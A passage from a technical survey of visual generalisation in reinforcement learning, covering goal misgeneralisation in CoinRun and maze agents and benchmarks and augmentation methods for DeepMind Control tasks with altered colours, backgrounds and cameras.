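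| Network | Saw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Saw feature removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, playing with invisible saws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Without the saw feature, the agent hit saws about 34 times as often, but the rates of its other failures barely changed. Without the feature for left-moving enemies, it hit those enemies about 29 times as often. It also hit more right-moving enemies, perhaps because enemies can turn round.

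The last row shows that the first edit only partly blinded the network to saws. When the saws were invisible, the unedited network failed because of them in 32 per cent of levels. The edited network failed because of visible saws in only 13 per cent, so it must have had other ways of detecting them. Repeating the edit made the agent at most about half blind to saws before its other abilities suffered.

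These causal tests are stronger evidence than a saliency map. Hilton and colleagues showed that detecting saws and enemies changes what the agent does, but they did not run a causal test on the coin feature, so they showed only that detecting coins is associated with a higher estimated value.

### The diversity hypothesis

Hilton and colleagues found the clearest features at the level of whole objects, where CoinRun's generator also varies the game most. It rearranges objects endlessly but draws them from a small stock of pictures. This led the team to propose the diversity hypothesis, which is that a network tends to form interpretable features at a given level of abstraction if and only if its training was varied enough at that level. They reasoned that varied training favours features that work everywhere, while a network trained with little variety can succeed with features that fit only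 its training levels. They expected the "if" half to hold often but not always, since a feature also has to be useful for the task.

To test the idea, they trained two networks at each of several numbers of levels, from 100 to 100,000. Two researchers independently rated eight features of each network without being told how many levels it had trained on. They judged whether each feature responded consistently to the same kind of object and whether its effect on the value made sense. For each number of levels, the table gives the two networks' average score on new levels and the average of the four sets of ratings.

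| Training levels | New levels completed (%) | Features rated interpretable (%) | Lowest and highest rating (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0 | 20 | 4–53 |
| 300 | 67.3 | 13 | 6–23 |
| 1,000 | 74.2 | 14 | 10–21 |
| 3,000 | 90.1 | 35 | 24–45 |
| 10,000 | 97.5 | 68 | 54–90 |
| 30,000 | 98.8 | 85 | 75–90 |
| 100,000 | 99.3 | 84 | 70–96 |

Every network completed more than 99 per cent of its training levels. Interpretability and scores on new levels both rose steeply as the number of training levels increased from 1,000 to 10,000. In a network trained on 100 levels, the value estimate rose smoothly over the episode, which suggests that the network had memorised how many steps remained. Its features focused on irrelevant background objects. The *Sonic* agents that relied on the on-screen clock had found a similar solution.

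The ratings are subjective. For one of the 100-level networks, one researcher called 53 per cent of the features interpretable and the other 9 per cent. The raters could also partly guess the number of levels from the smoothness of the value curves, and they stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear. Hilton and colleagues call the results illustrative and the hypothesis "highly unproven". They also retrained the network with machine-generated sprites to add visual variety, but a standard technique for drawing what a feature detects still produced only clouds of colour, which goes against a simple reading of the hypothesis. They suspect the game needs so little vision that small configurations of pixels are enough to solve it.

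Even if the hypothesis is right, it gives reason to expect good features only for things that vary in training. CoinRun varies the platforms, pits and enemies, but the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level.

### Moving the coin

Langosco and colleagues trained PPO agents on 100,000 ordinary CoinRun levels for 200 million steps, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place that the character could reach. The agents still dodged enemies and cleared pits, but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

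The paper distinguishes two ways an agent can fail in new conditions. In a failure of capability, the agent does nothing useful and dies or gets stuck. In goal misgeneralisation, it keeps its skills but earns little reward because it behaves as if it were pursuing something else. Langosco and colleagues formalise the distinction by comparing how well two models explain the agent's path. One describes an agent heading for some goal, and the other describes a simple device that reacts to what is in front of it. They call a failure goal misgeneralisation if reward is low and the goal-directed model fits better. On artificial paths through a grid, the method gave a path to the goal's old location a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, and a path that mostly wandered at random a probability of 0.07. The method requires too much computation for a game like CoinRun, so the researchers relied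 on watching the agent there.

An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it quite often, so the result needs a baseline. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment and measured one. The trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.1 per cent of 50,000 levels. A policy that chose at random among three rightward moves, without looking at the screen, collected it in 55.5 per cent. The trained agent's small advantage may simply come from surviving longer. In one level, the trained agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin visible behind it.

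Langosco and colleagues used a stricter baseline, the rate at which an agent would pick up an invisible coin. Their agents missed the real coin somewhat less often than they would have missed an invisible one, so the coin may have slightly influenced them.

When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels, agents missed it far less often at test, and more randomisation helped further. Shah, Varma and colleagues replicated the failure in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20 per cent of the level later collected coins placed anywhere.

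The agent's original behaviour might have come from a rule to go right or from heading for the tall wall at the end of the level. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent ran straight through it in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall, so it was going right rather than looking for the wall. The critic had learned something different, as its value estimate peaked just before the wall. Across 950 images from different stages of a level, the presence of a coin did not significantly change that estimate.

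The actor and critic share an encoder, so this disagreement must arise in how each uses the encoder's features. The disagreement also limits what we can infer from value attributions like those of Hilton and colleagues, because an object that affects the critic's estimate may not affect the action.

### Seeing an object without pursuing it

An agent might run past a coin through a failure of perception, where its encoder doesn't register the coin there, or a failure of goal, where the encoder registers the coin but the policy doesn't respond to it. The two failures need different remedies and can't be distinguished by behaviour alone.

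The evidence on what CoinRun agents responded to is mixed. The researchers who moved the coin also tested the network that Hilton and colleagues had published, and it ran past the coin as their own agents had. The modified levels also lacked the speed squares the network had trained with, so the coin's position was not the only change. The network failed fewer than 1 per cent of ordinary levels and had a recognisable coin feature, but the problem had gone unnoticed because the coin was next to the end wall in every level used to train, test or interpret it. When the researchers repeated the feature analysis on levels with moved coins, coins appeared in several features, mixed with saws or patches of ground. The encoder may therefore have detected coins reliably only in their usual surroundings.

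Mazes provide cleaner evidence. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on Procgen's Maze, where the agent is a mouse, with the cheese always in the top right corner. When they then placed the cheese at random, the mouse kept going to the corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined a related agent from the same project, trained with the cheese anywhere in a five-by-five area at the top right. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverge, the mouse reached the cheese about 71 per cent of the time and otherwise often went to the corner. A simple statistical model using three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the fork, predicted the mouse's choice correctly 82.4 per cent of the time. The mouse was more likely to go to the cheese when it was nearer.

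Mini and colleagues found that 11 of the 128 channels in one layer track the cheese's location. They replaced the activity in these channels with activity from another maze. When the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, the most probable move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of cases, compared with 11 per cent when it was in the same place. Raising just one of the layer's 32,768 activation values was often enough to send the mouse to a chosen spot. But when the copied activity corresponded to cheese far from the corner, the mouse could still ignore it, as it ignored real cheese there. The encoder represented the cheese's location, but the rest of the network used it only in some mazes, which is the best evidence that an agent can perceive an object and still not pursue it.

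Goal misgeneralisation also occurs when the agent doesn't have to recognise objects in an image. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues gave agents a grid of yes-or-no entries describing the maze instead of a picture. Agents trained with the cheese in the corner still went to the corner when the cheese was placed elsewhere.

Moving an object changes the underlying state, so it is not a purely visual shift. A test that only recoloured CoinRun would not have revealed the "go right" shortcut, since going right works equally well in any colours.

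### Colour against shape

In a second maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues tested whether an agent followed colour or shape. They trained it to reach a randomly placed yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way. It seemed to have learned to go to the yellow object.

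Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents and found a more complicated explanation. Shrinking the game's picture to 64 by 64 pixels made the line invisible about half the time, but the gem only about 20 per cent of the time. The original preference may therefore have been partly due to what the agents could see. They redrew both objects in pure colours that stayed visible, simplified the maze, and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training levels.

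Most of these agents still chose the yellow gem over a red line, but many chose the line when it was green. The network receives the image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is red plus green. An agent that had learned to find the yellow line in the green channel would therefore go to a green line, while one that relied on the red channel would not. With plain black backgrounds, an agent's choice between a green and a red line accounted for about 56 per cent of the variation in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line. The apparent preference for colour over shape was thus largely an arbitrary choice of channel, which retraining with a new seed could reverse.

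The latest follow-up, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), found that shape tended to matter more than colour, the opposite of the earlier result. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach objects that combined three colours and four shapes, and tested them on all 276 pairs from a larger set of 24 objects. The images were 128 by 128 pixels, twice as wide and high as Procgen's, which may have made shapes easier to distinguish.

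The agents' choices were also consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score A − score B)).

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7 per cent of the rest, although training had not required the agents to rank objects. Most of the agents had trained on one goal object and then on a second, and they continued to favour features of the first. If the two objects shared a feature, such as colour, the agents learned less about the second object's shape. Two agents that finish training on the same task can therefore respond to different cues. Brown and Young used one network design and one seed per agent, so their finding about shape may not apply to other networks.

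### Whether training determined the goal

It is debatable whether these agents learned anything wrong. In ordinary CoinRun levels, "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward, so training gave the agents no evidence that the designers intended the first. Langosco and colleagues largely accept this. They argue that when training leaves the goal open, failure is unavoidable unless the algorithm's built-in tendencies happen to match what the designer wanted. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes the same point formally, defining pairs of goals that produce identical behaviour in training and different behaviour elsewhere.

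The objection is strongest for the yellow line. The training reward doesn't determine whether a yellow gem or a red line is the better substitute, and Langosco and colleagues call the result misgeneralisation only if the designer wanted lines. The objection is weaker for the coin, because the game rewards touching the coin wherever it is. A policy that always goes to the coin is optimal in both the original and the modified levels, although training gave the agent no way to identify it as the right one.

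The objection implies that the fault lies in the benchmark's choice of levels rather than in the learning algorithm. Very little extra information may be enough to identify the intended goal. Armstrong and colleagues had an agent collect unrewarded images from 50 levels in which the coin had been moved. A proprietary algorithm then proposed two possible goals, and a person picked the right one by comparing two pictures. After further training in the new levels, the agent collected the coin 71.7 per cent of the time, against 59.1 per cent for the ordinary agent. Because of that further training, this was not a zero-shot test.

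The objection also doesn't apply when the training data favoured the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear in larger and larger areas around the top right corner, so going to the corner no longer always worked. Agents improved, but kept using location as a cue until the area was quite large.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain why an agent can learn to always go to the corner even when some training levels put the cheese elsewhere. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1 per cent of training levels. Always going to the corner lowers the agent's average return by at most 0.01, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score may produce this agent. In their experiments, ordinary training produced corner-seeking agents until about 10 per cent of levels had the cheese elsewhere. When the misleading cue was a dish that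 usually held the cheese, having the cheese outside the dish in 1 per cent of levels was enough to prevent agents from learning to follow the cue.

They also tried choosing training levels by regret, the difference between the best achievable return and the agent's own. A corner-seeking agent has high regret on levels where the cheese is not in the corner, so this method selects those levels more often. With this change, having the cheese elsewhere in 1 per cent of levels was enough in the corner maze as well. The method needs a good estimate of the best achievable return, and in a harder game with keys and chests, one version with a poor estimate did worse than ordinary training. It also can't select levels with the cheese elsewhere if none ever come up.

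## DeepMind Control tasks with changed colours, backgrounds and cameras

Another family of benchmarks makes purely visual changes, whereas the CoinRun researchers moved an object. They use the DeepMind Control Suite (DMControl), a set of simulated robot tasks that DeepMind released in 2018. In cartpole swingup, the agent slides a cart back and forth to swing a pole upright and balance it. In walker walk, the agent moves the joints of a two-legged figure to make it walk. In ball in cup, it swings a cup to catch a ball on a string. An episode normally has 1,000 time steps, each worth a reward between 0 and 1, so returns run from 0 to 1,000.

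### Why a static background cannot test filtering

By 2020, agents that learned DMControl tasks from images did about as well as agents that received positions and speeds directly. This is little evidence that the image-based agents could pick out a robot in a cluttered scene. Stone, Ramirez and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Distracting Control Suite* that the original tasks have one camera view, one kind of lighting and one static background. The agent therefore has no changes in the image to filter out, because they all reflect something the task depends on.

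A simplified network shows why this matters. Suppose one of the encoder's features is a weighted sum of pixels:

feature = (weighted sum of robot pixels) + (weighted sum of background pixels).

If the background never changes, the second term is constant and later layers can cancel it by subtracting a fixed number, so large weights on the background don't hurt the agent's performance in training. When the background changes, the second term changes too, and the later layers receive values they were not trained on. The agent then fails even though it hasn't learned a shortcut, as in the earlier example of a wall that turns purple.

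*Natural Environment Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wu and Pineau, 2018) introduced video backgrounds to deal with this problem. It replaced the plain backgrounds of Atari games and simulated robots with natural video, so much of the image changed for reasons unrelated to the agent's actions. Two later benchmarks applied the idea to DMControl.

### Distractions on a scale from 0 to 1

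The Distracting Control Suite varies the camera position, the colours of all objects and the background. A number β between 0 and 1 sets the strength of each distraction. For the camera, β = 0.2 allows each viewing angle to change by up to 18 degrees and the distance to range from 0.9 to 1.3 times the original. At β = 1, the angles can change by up to 90 degrees and the distance can range from 0.5 to 2.5 times the original. For colour, β is the most that an object's red, green or blue value can differ from the original, on a scale from 0 to 1. The backgrounds come from up to 60 videos, and in one experiment β sets how strongly the video shows through the original sky. Each distraction can stay fixed for an episode (static) or change smoothly during it (dynamic). DMC-VB, a later dataset for testing encoders, also includes static and dynamic distractors.

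Stone and colleagues tested two learning algorithms, soft actor-critic (SAC) and QT-Opt. Both train a critic, Q(o, a), which estimates the return the agent will get if it takes action a after receiving image o. Training moves this estimate towards a target,

y = r + γ Q′(o′, a′),

where o′ is the next image, a′ is the action chosen there and Q′ is a slowly updated copy of the critic. SAC also trains an actor to choose actions that the critic rates highly. QT-Opt has no actor and searches for the action with the highest rating.

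The researchers ran each algorithm with and without random cropping, a simple form of data augmentation. Each time the network learns from a stored image, RAD first crops the image to a slightly smaller window at a random position. This shifts the robot a few pixels in the image without changing the reward, so the critic learns to give similar estimates for small displacements. DrQ averages over two random windows, both in the target and in the critic's own estimate, which makes learning less noisy. On the original tasks, cropping raised SAC's mean return from 265 to 836 with RAD and 808 with DrQ.

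In the zero-shot test, agents trained without distractions and then faced one kind at a time. The best methods lost half their score at these strengths:

| Distraction | Strength at which the score halves |
|---|---|
| Colour | 0.6 |
| Camera | 0.2 |
| Background video blended with the sky | below 0.1 |

A background video at less than a tenth of full strength halved the return, even though the video was faint and the robot was still clearly visible. Whether the distractions moved made little difference. The table shows that these agents depended heavily on a part of the image the task doesn't require, but it doesn't show that backgrounds are six times as harmful as colours, because the three scales are in different units.

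Training with the distractions helped with camera changes and especially with backgrounds, but hardly at all with colours. As the number of training videos grew, agents did worse on those videos and better on new ones, though the improvement eventually levelled off.

### Combined distractions and the blind baseline

Stone and colleagues then combined all three distractions in both training and testing, so the scores measure how well an agent learns with distractions present rather than how well it copes with a change of appearance. The easy setting uses β = 0.1 for camera and colour with four background videos, and the medium setting uses β = 0.2 with eight.

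If each distraction removed a fixed share of the score independently of the others, the combined effect would be the product of the three. For SAC with DrQ in the static easy setting, agents kept 0.81 of their undistracted score with camera changes alone, 1.01 with colour changes (no measurable loss) and 0.41 with video backgrounds. The product is

0.81 × 1.01 × 0.41 ≈ 0.33,

but agents that faced all three kept only 0.21. The table gives this case and three others.

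| Method and setting | Camera | Colour | Background | Product | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC + DrQ, static, easy | 0.81 | 1.01 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| QT-Opt + RAD, static, easy | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| SAC + DrQ, dynamic, easy | 0.72 | 1.02 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| QT-Opt + RAD, dynamic, medium | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.13 |

The combined score was below the product in all 16 cases compared. Testing one distraction at a time would therefore have overestimated how well these agents cope with several at once. One possible reason is that every agent had the same 500,000 training steps. Several distractions together may slow learning so much that an agent is still far from fully trained after those steps, even if its network could eventually learn to ignore them all.

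The researchers estimated the floor by turning the camera backwards so that the agent saw nothing relevant to the task. In the dynamic medium setting, the other agents barely outperformed this blind baseline. Plain SAC averaged 86 and QT-Opt with RAD averaged 103, compared with 265 and 820 without distractions. The setting was too hard to distinguish good methods from poor ones. The ratios in the table also overstate how much skill survived, because a blind agent would earn part of each combined score.

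The easy setting did distinguish between methods, and it changed their order. SAC and QT-Opt with RAD were about equal on the original tasks (836 and 820), but with static easy distractions they scored 182 and 317.

### One training scene and four tests

Hansen and Wang (2020) introduced the DMControl Generalization Benchmark (DMControl-GB) in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation*. The agent trains in one fixed scene and is tested zero-shot on altered versions of it. Two tests, color-easy and color-hard, randomise the colours of the background, the floor and the robot. Video-easy replaces the sky with a natural video, while video-hard replaces the whole background, including the floor.

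Scores can fall sharply when the floor is replaced. An agent trained with RAD averaged 606 on walker walk in video-easy and 56 in video-hard. Hansen and Wang suspect that agents rely on cues such as the robot's shadow, which may be correlated with reward in training but may be absent in the test. The shadow moves with the robot, so agents could use it as a shortcut in a way they could not use a fixed sky. Confirming that they rely on it would require a test that removes only the shadow.

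Video-hard would be unfair if agents needed to see the floor to do the task, but a later experiment suggests that they don't. Fang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations*, trained DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a predictive model of its environment, on eight DMControl tasks. Its average score was 767 with the full scene and 769 when a mask left only the robot and task objects visible. Agents can therefore learn these tasks without the background, so a large drop in video-hard is evidence that an agent depends on something it doesn't need.

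*Measuring Visual Generalization in Continuous Control from Pixels* (Grigsby and Qi, 2020) describes DMControl Remastered, which covers a wider range of changes. A random seed sets the textures, colours, lighting and camera, so researchers can train agents on some appearances and test them on others, much as they do with levels in Procgen. Grigsby and Qi found that altering the training images improved generalisation more than self-supervised learning did.

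### From SODA to saliency-guided training

Random cropping teaches an agent to tolerate small displacements, and RAD's score of 56 shows that this is little help against a new background. Stronger augmentation is an obvious remedy. Hansen and Wang considered random convolution, which passes the image through a randomly chosen filter and so changes its colours and textures, and introduced random overlay, which blends it with an unrelated photograph:

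altered image = (1 − α) × original image + α × photograph.

The photographs came from a collection of 1.8 million scenes, and α was set to 0.5. Training an agent directly on strongly altered images often makes learning unstable. With random convolution, SAC either failed to solve the tasks or settled on a poor policy.

Their method, soft data augmentation (SODA), alternates between two kinds of training. In one, the agent learns the task from unaltered images (apart from cropping). In the other, the program alters an image o to get o′ and passes o′ through the agent's encoder and two small extra networks, which produce a vector ẑ. A slowly updated copy of the encoder processes the unaltered image and produces a vector z*. After scaling both vectors to length 1, training reduces

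loss = ‖ẑ − z*‖².

This trains the encoder to produce similar features for images of the robot with and without a photograph overlaid. The actor and critic never receive altered images, but they benefit indirectly because they use the same encoder. The researchers discard the extra networks after training.

SVEA, which Hansen, Su and Wang (2021) describe in *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation*, needs no extra networks. It computes the critic's target from an unaltered next image, then trains the critic to predict that target from both the unaltered current image and an altered copy. Altering the next image as well would make learning noisy, because the same experience would produce a different target each time. The actor trains only on unaltered images and, as in SODA, benefits from the altered ones through a shared encoder.

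SODA and SVEA treat every part of the image alike. SGQN, from *Look Where You Look!* (Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues, 2022), also uses a saliency map of the critic's estimate for the chosen action. It keeps the small share of pixels with the strongest effect and blacks out the rest. A penalty on the difference between the critic's estimates for the masked and full images pushes the critic to rely on fewer pixels. The network also has to predict the mask from the encoder's features of an altered image, so those features must preserve the locations of the important pixels.

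SGQN identifies these pixels using only the critic's current behaviour. If the critic already relied on a shadow, the mask could include that shadow, and the penalty would then do nothing to remove the reliance.

### Scores on video-hard

*Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods with the one it introduces, T2RD. T2RD splits the encoder's output into content and style, and gives the policy only the content. To encourage a clean split, it combines the content of an altered image with the style of the original and tries to reconstruct the original's features. It also uses the content to predict the next step, because information that helps predict the effects of actions is more likely to matter for the task. The last column is the mean across the five tasks.

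| Method | Walker walk | Walker stand | Ball in cup | Finger spin | Cartpole swingup | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ (2020) | 121 | 252 | 100 | 38 | 136 | 129 |
| SODA (2020) | 312 | 771 | 327 | 302 | 429 | 428 |
| SVEA (2021) | 385 | 834 | 403 | 335 | 393 | 470 |
| SGQN (2022) | 739 | 851 | 782 | 822 | 544 | 748 |
| T2RD (2026) | 444 | 895 | 616 | 833 | 725 | 703 |

The largest improvements came by 2022. On video-hard, T2RD leads by a wide margin on cartpole and by small ones on walker stand and finger spin, but SGQN is far ahead on walker walk. PIE-G, which uses an encoder pretrained on photographs, matches SGQN on ball in cup. Wang and colleagues describe T2RD as the state of the art because it has the best score in 9 of 15 comparisons across color-hard, video-easy and video-hard. However, SGQN, which is four years older, has a higher mean score on video-hard, the hardest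 of the three tests.

Fang and colleagues report higher scores for some newer methods, on a set of tasks that includes cheetah run instead of ball in cup.

| Method | Walker walk | Walker stand | Cheetah run | Finger spin | Cartpole swingup | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ | 110 | 278 | 38 | 54 | 168 | 130 |
| SODA | 175 | 406 | 118 | 310 | 346 | 271 |
| SVEA | 348 | 814 | 105 | 353 | 510 | 426 |
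| SGQN | 634 | 870 | 135 | 710 | 599 | 590 |
| SMG | 814 | 955 | 303 | 910 | 764 | 749 |
| FTR | 900 | 912 | 446 | 904 | 646 | 762 |
| ACO-MoE | 920 | 971 | 761 | 490 | 845 | 797 |

The two tables can't be merged into one ranking because their scores differ even on the tasks they share. SODA scores 771 on walker stand in one table and 406 in the other, and SGQN's scores on walker walk and finger spin differ by more than 100 points. These differences are larger than most of the margins between leading methods.

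SMG learns separate features for the relevant and irrelevant parts of the scene. FTR selects task-relevant objects with an image-segmentation model and keeps adapting in the test environment, so its score is not zero-shot. Fang and colleagues' ACO-MoE is a separate network that processes each image before the policy receives it, repairing damaged pixels and replacing the background with a constant colour.

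ACO-MoE has the highest mean but comes well behind SMG and FTR on finger spin, probably because its DreamerV3 policy is weak on that task rather than because of the visual changes. The policy scores only 543 with clean images, so its test score of 490 is a drop of about a tenth. ACO-MoE's lead is largest on cheetah run, but part of that lead may come from a policy that runs better in any scene. The policy scores 749 there on clean images, while the best agent that Stone and colleagues trained reached 546 without any distractions. Readers need the clean-image scores as well as the test scores to see either problem.

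### Training images that resemble the test

ACO-MoE's cleaning network also had an advantage because its training data included images with the benchmark's own colour and video distractions, paired with clean versions. The policy did not train on these images, but this kind of distraction was not new to the system as a whole.

Other methods, which overlay random photographs on training images, have a milder version of the same problem. The resulting images somewhat resemble test scenes of a robot in front of a natural video, although the photograph also covers the robot and doesn't move. High scores might therefore reflect the similarity between augmentation and test rather than a general ability to find what matters.

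Hansen and Wang's own results on video-easy support this suspicion. The table gives means over their five tasks.

| Training method | Alteration | Mean return on video-easy |
|---|---|---|
| RAD | Cropping only | 521 |
| SAC | Random convolution | 277 |
| SODA | Random convolution | 583 |
| SAC | Photograph overlay | 743 |
| SODA | Photograph overlay | 810 |

SODA scored only 62 points higher than cropping when it used random convolution, but 289 points higher when it used overlay. SAC trained directly on overlaid images scored 743, so most of SODA's advantage over RAD came from the choice of alteration rather than from how SODA applies it. SAC's score of 277 with convolution is weaker evidence because those agents had also failed to learn the task properly.

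Wang and colleagues see the same weakness across the field. They write that how well a method generalises depends heavily on which augmentation it uses, so they train T2RD on a random mixture of overlay and convolution.

The results on color-hard are evidence against the objection, because overlay helped there even though a photograph laid over the scene looks little like a scene with repainted objects. SODA trained with overlay averaged 826 on color-hard, against 568 for RAD. Hansen and Wang also report that overlay generalised to the random colours about as well as convolution did, although convolution changes colours directly.

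### Rotations, shifts and SADA

Almuzairee, Hansen and Christensen (2024), in *A Recipe for Unbounded Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, argue that earlier benchmarks did not test for failures caused by geometric changes, such as when a tilted or displaced camera moves objects within the image. Colour and video tests are photometric, meaning they change the colour and light of pixels but leave objects where they are. Their benchmark, DMC-GB2, adds rotations, shifts and combinations of the two to these tests. Six of its 12 tests are photometric and six are geometric, and each is either an easy or a hard version.

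They also explain why SVEA should fail the geometric tests. A convolutional encoder can learn to produce the same features for a red robot and a blue one, but when the image rotates, its features move too. SVEA's actor trains only on features from unaltered images, so it has never trained on these moved features. SVEA may fall short even for colour changes, because the critic's later layers can meet the training objective by correcting for differences in the features, and the actor doesn't share those layers.

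SADA trains the actor on both unaltered and altered images. The critic always scores the actor's choices using the unaltered image, since the right action is the same for both and the unaltered image is easier to evaluate. The critic is also trained on both kinds of image but, as in SVEA, its target comes from an unaltered one.

Almuzairee and colleagues trained agents under different sets of strong augmentations. The photometric set was convolution, overlay and both together, and the geometric set was rotation, larger shifts and both together. In the table, "matching" means the agent trained only on the set that corresponds to the test. "Naive" means the program altered every image, including those used for the critic's target. DrQ used only its usual small shifts, so it is the closest to a non-matching condition. Each score is a mean over six tasks in the hard version of the test.

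| Hard test | DrQ | Naive, matching | SVEA, matching | SADA, matching | SADA, both sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random colours | 400 | 739 | 778 | 846 | 762 |
| Video background | 72 | 408 | 395 | 512 | 441 |
| Rotation | 160 | 507 | 254 | 760 | 761 |
| Shift | 182 | 419 | 310 | 680 | 698 |

Matching augmentation has a large effect. On the video test, the naive method scores more than five times as high as DrQ and slightly higher than SVEA. Under these conditions, SVEA's more careful procedure brings no benefit on video backgrounds, so it doesn't explain all of SVEA's improvement over DrQ.

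The choice of method still matters, as the SADA columns show. SADA scores higher than the naive method and SVEA on all four tests with the same alterations. It also loses less when training covers both sets. On the video test, adding the geometric set reduces the naive method's score from 408 to 168 and SVEA's from 395 to 277, but SADA's only from 512 to 441. This smaller drop is an advantage when nobody knows in advance which kind of change an agent will meet.

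Some runs were unstable, which the averages don't show. When SADA trained on geometric alterations alone, it scored 797 on catching the ball under hard rotation, with a standard deviation of 352. One failed run in five would produce figures like these, so differences of a few dozen points between columns may depend on whether a single run failed.

SADA trained its agent on images rotated by up to 180 degrees, so the rotated test probably contained little that was new to the agent. The score of 760 shows that the agent had learned to act correctly in rotated images and that these still contained the information it needed. It doesn't show how the agent would handle a change it had not seen in training.

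A more demanding test would be to train agents only on colour changes and overlays, then test them on rotated images. Almuzairee and colleagues did not do this, because they tested agents trained on a single set of changes only on changes of the same kind. They found that SADA, trained on both sets, scored higher than the other methods on the Distracting Control Suite. This is a partial test of transfer, because moving a camera around a robot reveals different sides of it, which rotating or shifting a flat image cannot do.

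### Augmentation as a statement of what is irrelevant

One good reply to the complaint about matching is that augmentation is a legitimate part of specifying the task. An agent that trains in a single scene cannot learn from its reward that the sky is irrelevant, just as CoinRun agents could not learn that the coin mattered more than the right-hand wall. Someone has to supply this information, and altering the sky in training images while keeping the rewards the same does so directly. On this view, a benchmark can fairly measure how well an agent uses augmentation.

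Stone and colleagues similarly treat randomising a simulator during training as a possible solution, and the distractions in their suite as part of the problem to be solved. The agent can't control those distractions or request more examples of them. By this standard, overlaying photographs from an unrelated collection is fair, but training on the benchmark's own distractions makes the test much less informative.

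The reply has two limits. First, a designer can be wrong about which visual changes don't matter. Random recolouring is harmless in walker walk but would stop an agent from matching keys to locks in Procgen's Heist. Second, if an agent is robust only to changes that its designer listed, its score partly measures the designer's foresight. Such an agent may be adequate for a factory with known lighting, but not for a setting where nobody can list the changes beforehand.

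Tests with kinds of change absent from training can show how far robustness extends. In *VIGOR*, Park, Myung and colleagues (2026) trained agents that plan with a learned model of the environment, using photograph overlay as the strong augmentation. Their method requires predictions from an overlaid image to agree with those from a nearly unaltered one. They report that agents still generalised well when overlay was replaced with very different augmentations, and they conclude that the consistency requirement matters more than the choice of augmentation. SODA's results on video-easy suggest the opposite, though each conclusion may hold for its own method.

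Fang and colleagues tested ACO-MoE on six kinds of image damage absent from its training data: defocus blur, frost, patches that covered part of the image, altered colour saturation, shadows and shot noise. Average returns ranged from 536 to 744, or 70 to 97 per cent of the 769 scored on undamaged images. Some of the six kinds resembled damage the network had trained on, which included motion blur, snow and another form of random noise. The result shows that robustness can extend to similar kinds of change, but it is weaker evidence about unrelated ones.

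## RL-ViGen: visual changes across driving, navigation, manipulation and locomotion

The DMControl benchmarks show a robot from the outside, usually near the centre of a sparse scene, so a method that does well on them may not cope with visual changes in other kinds of images. In *RL-ViGen*, Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested this by running the same methods in five domains. They were concerned that researchers treated DMControl-GB as a gold standard and might be designing methods to fit it.

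### Five domains, with one fixed training scene

| Domain | Simulator | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | CARLA | Drives on a highway, with a first-person view |
| Indoor navigation | Habitat | Finds the place shown in a goal picture, with a first-person view |
| Hand manipulation | Adroit | Opens a door, uses a hammer or turns a pen with a simulated hand |
| Tabletop manipulation | Robosuite | Opens a door, lifts a block or, with two arms, fits a peg into a hole |
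| Locomotion | DMControl | Makes a four-legged robot stand or walk |

Each agent trains in one fixed scene and is then tested in altered ones without further training. The five kinds of change are to appearance (colours, textures and video backgrounds), lighting, camera view, scene structure (such as road layout) and the robot's body. Yuan and colleagues report detailed results for appearance and lighting in all five domains, but for camera view only with the Adroit hand, for scene structure only in CARLA and for robot bodies only in Robosuite. So if a method does well with a new camera view, we can't tell whether it handles camera changes in general or only in hand tasks.

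The benchmark includes eight algorithms in one codebase, because earlier comparisons mixed different base algorithms and settings. CURL, DrQ and its successor DrQ-v2 are designed mainly to learn quickly from images, while VRL3 is a specialist method for Adroit. The other four are designed for robustness: SVEA, SGQN, SRM and PIE-G, which uses an encoder pretrained on photographs.

DrQ and DrQ-v2 barely learned the Adroit tasks, so Yuan and colleagues rebuilt the other methods on top of VRL3 for those tasks. PIE-G in Adroit therefore has the same encoder as PIE-G elsewhere, but only part of the same learning algorithm.

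### How SRM alters an image

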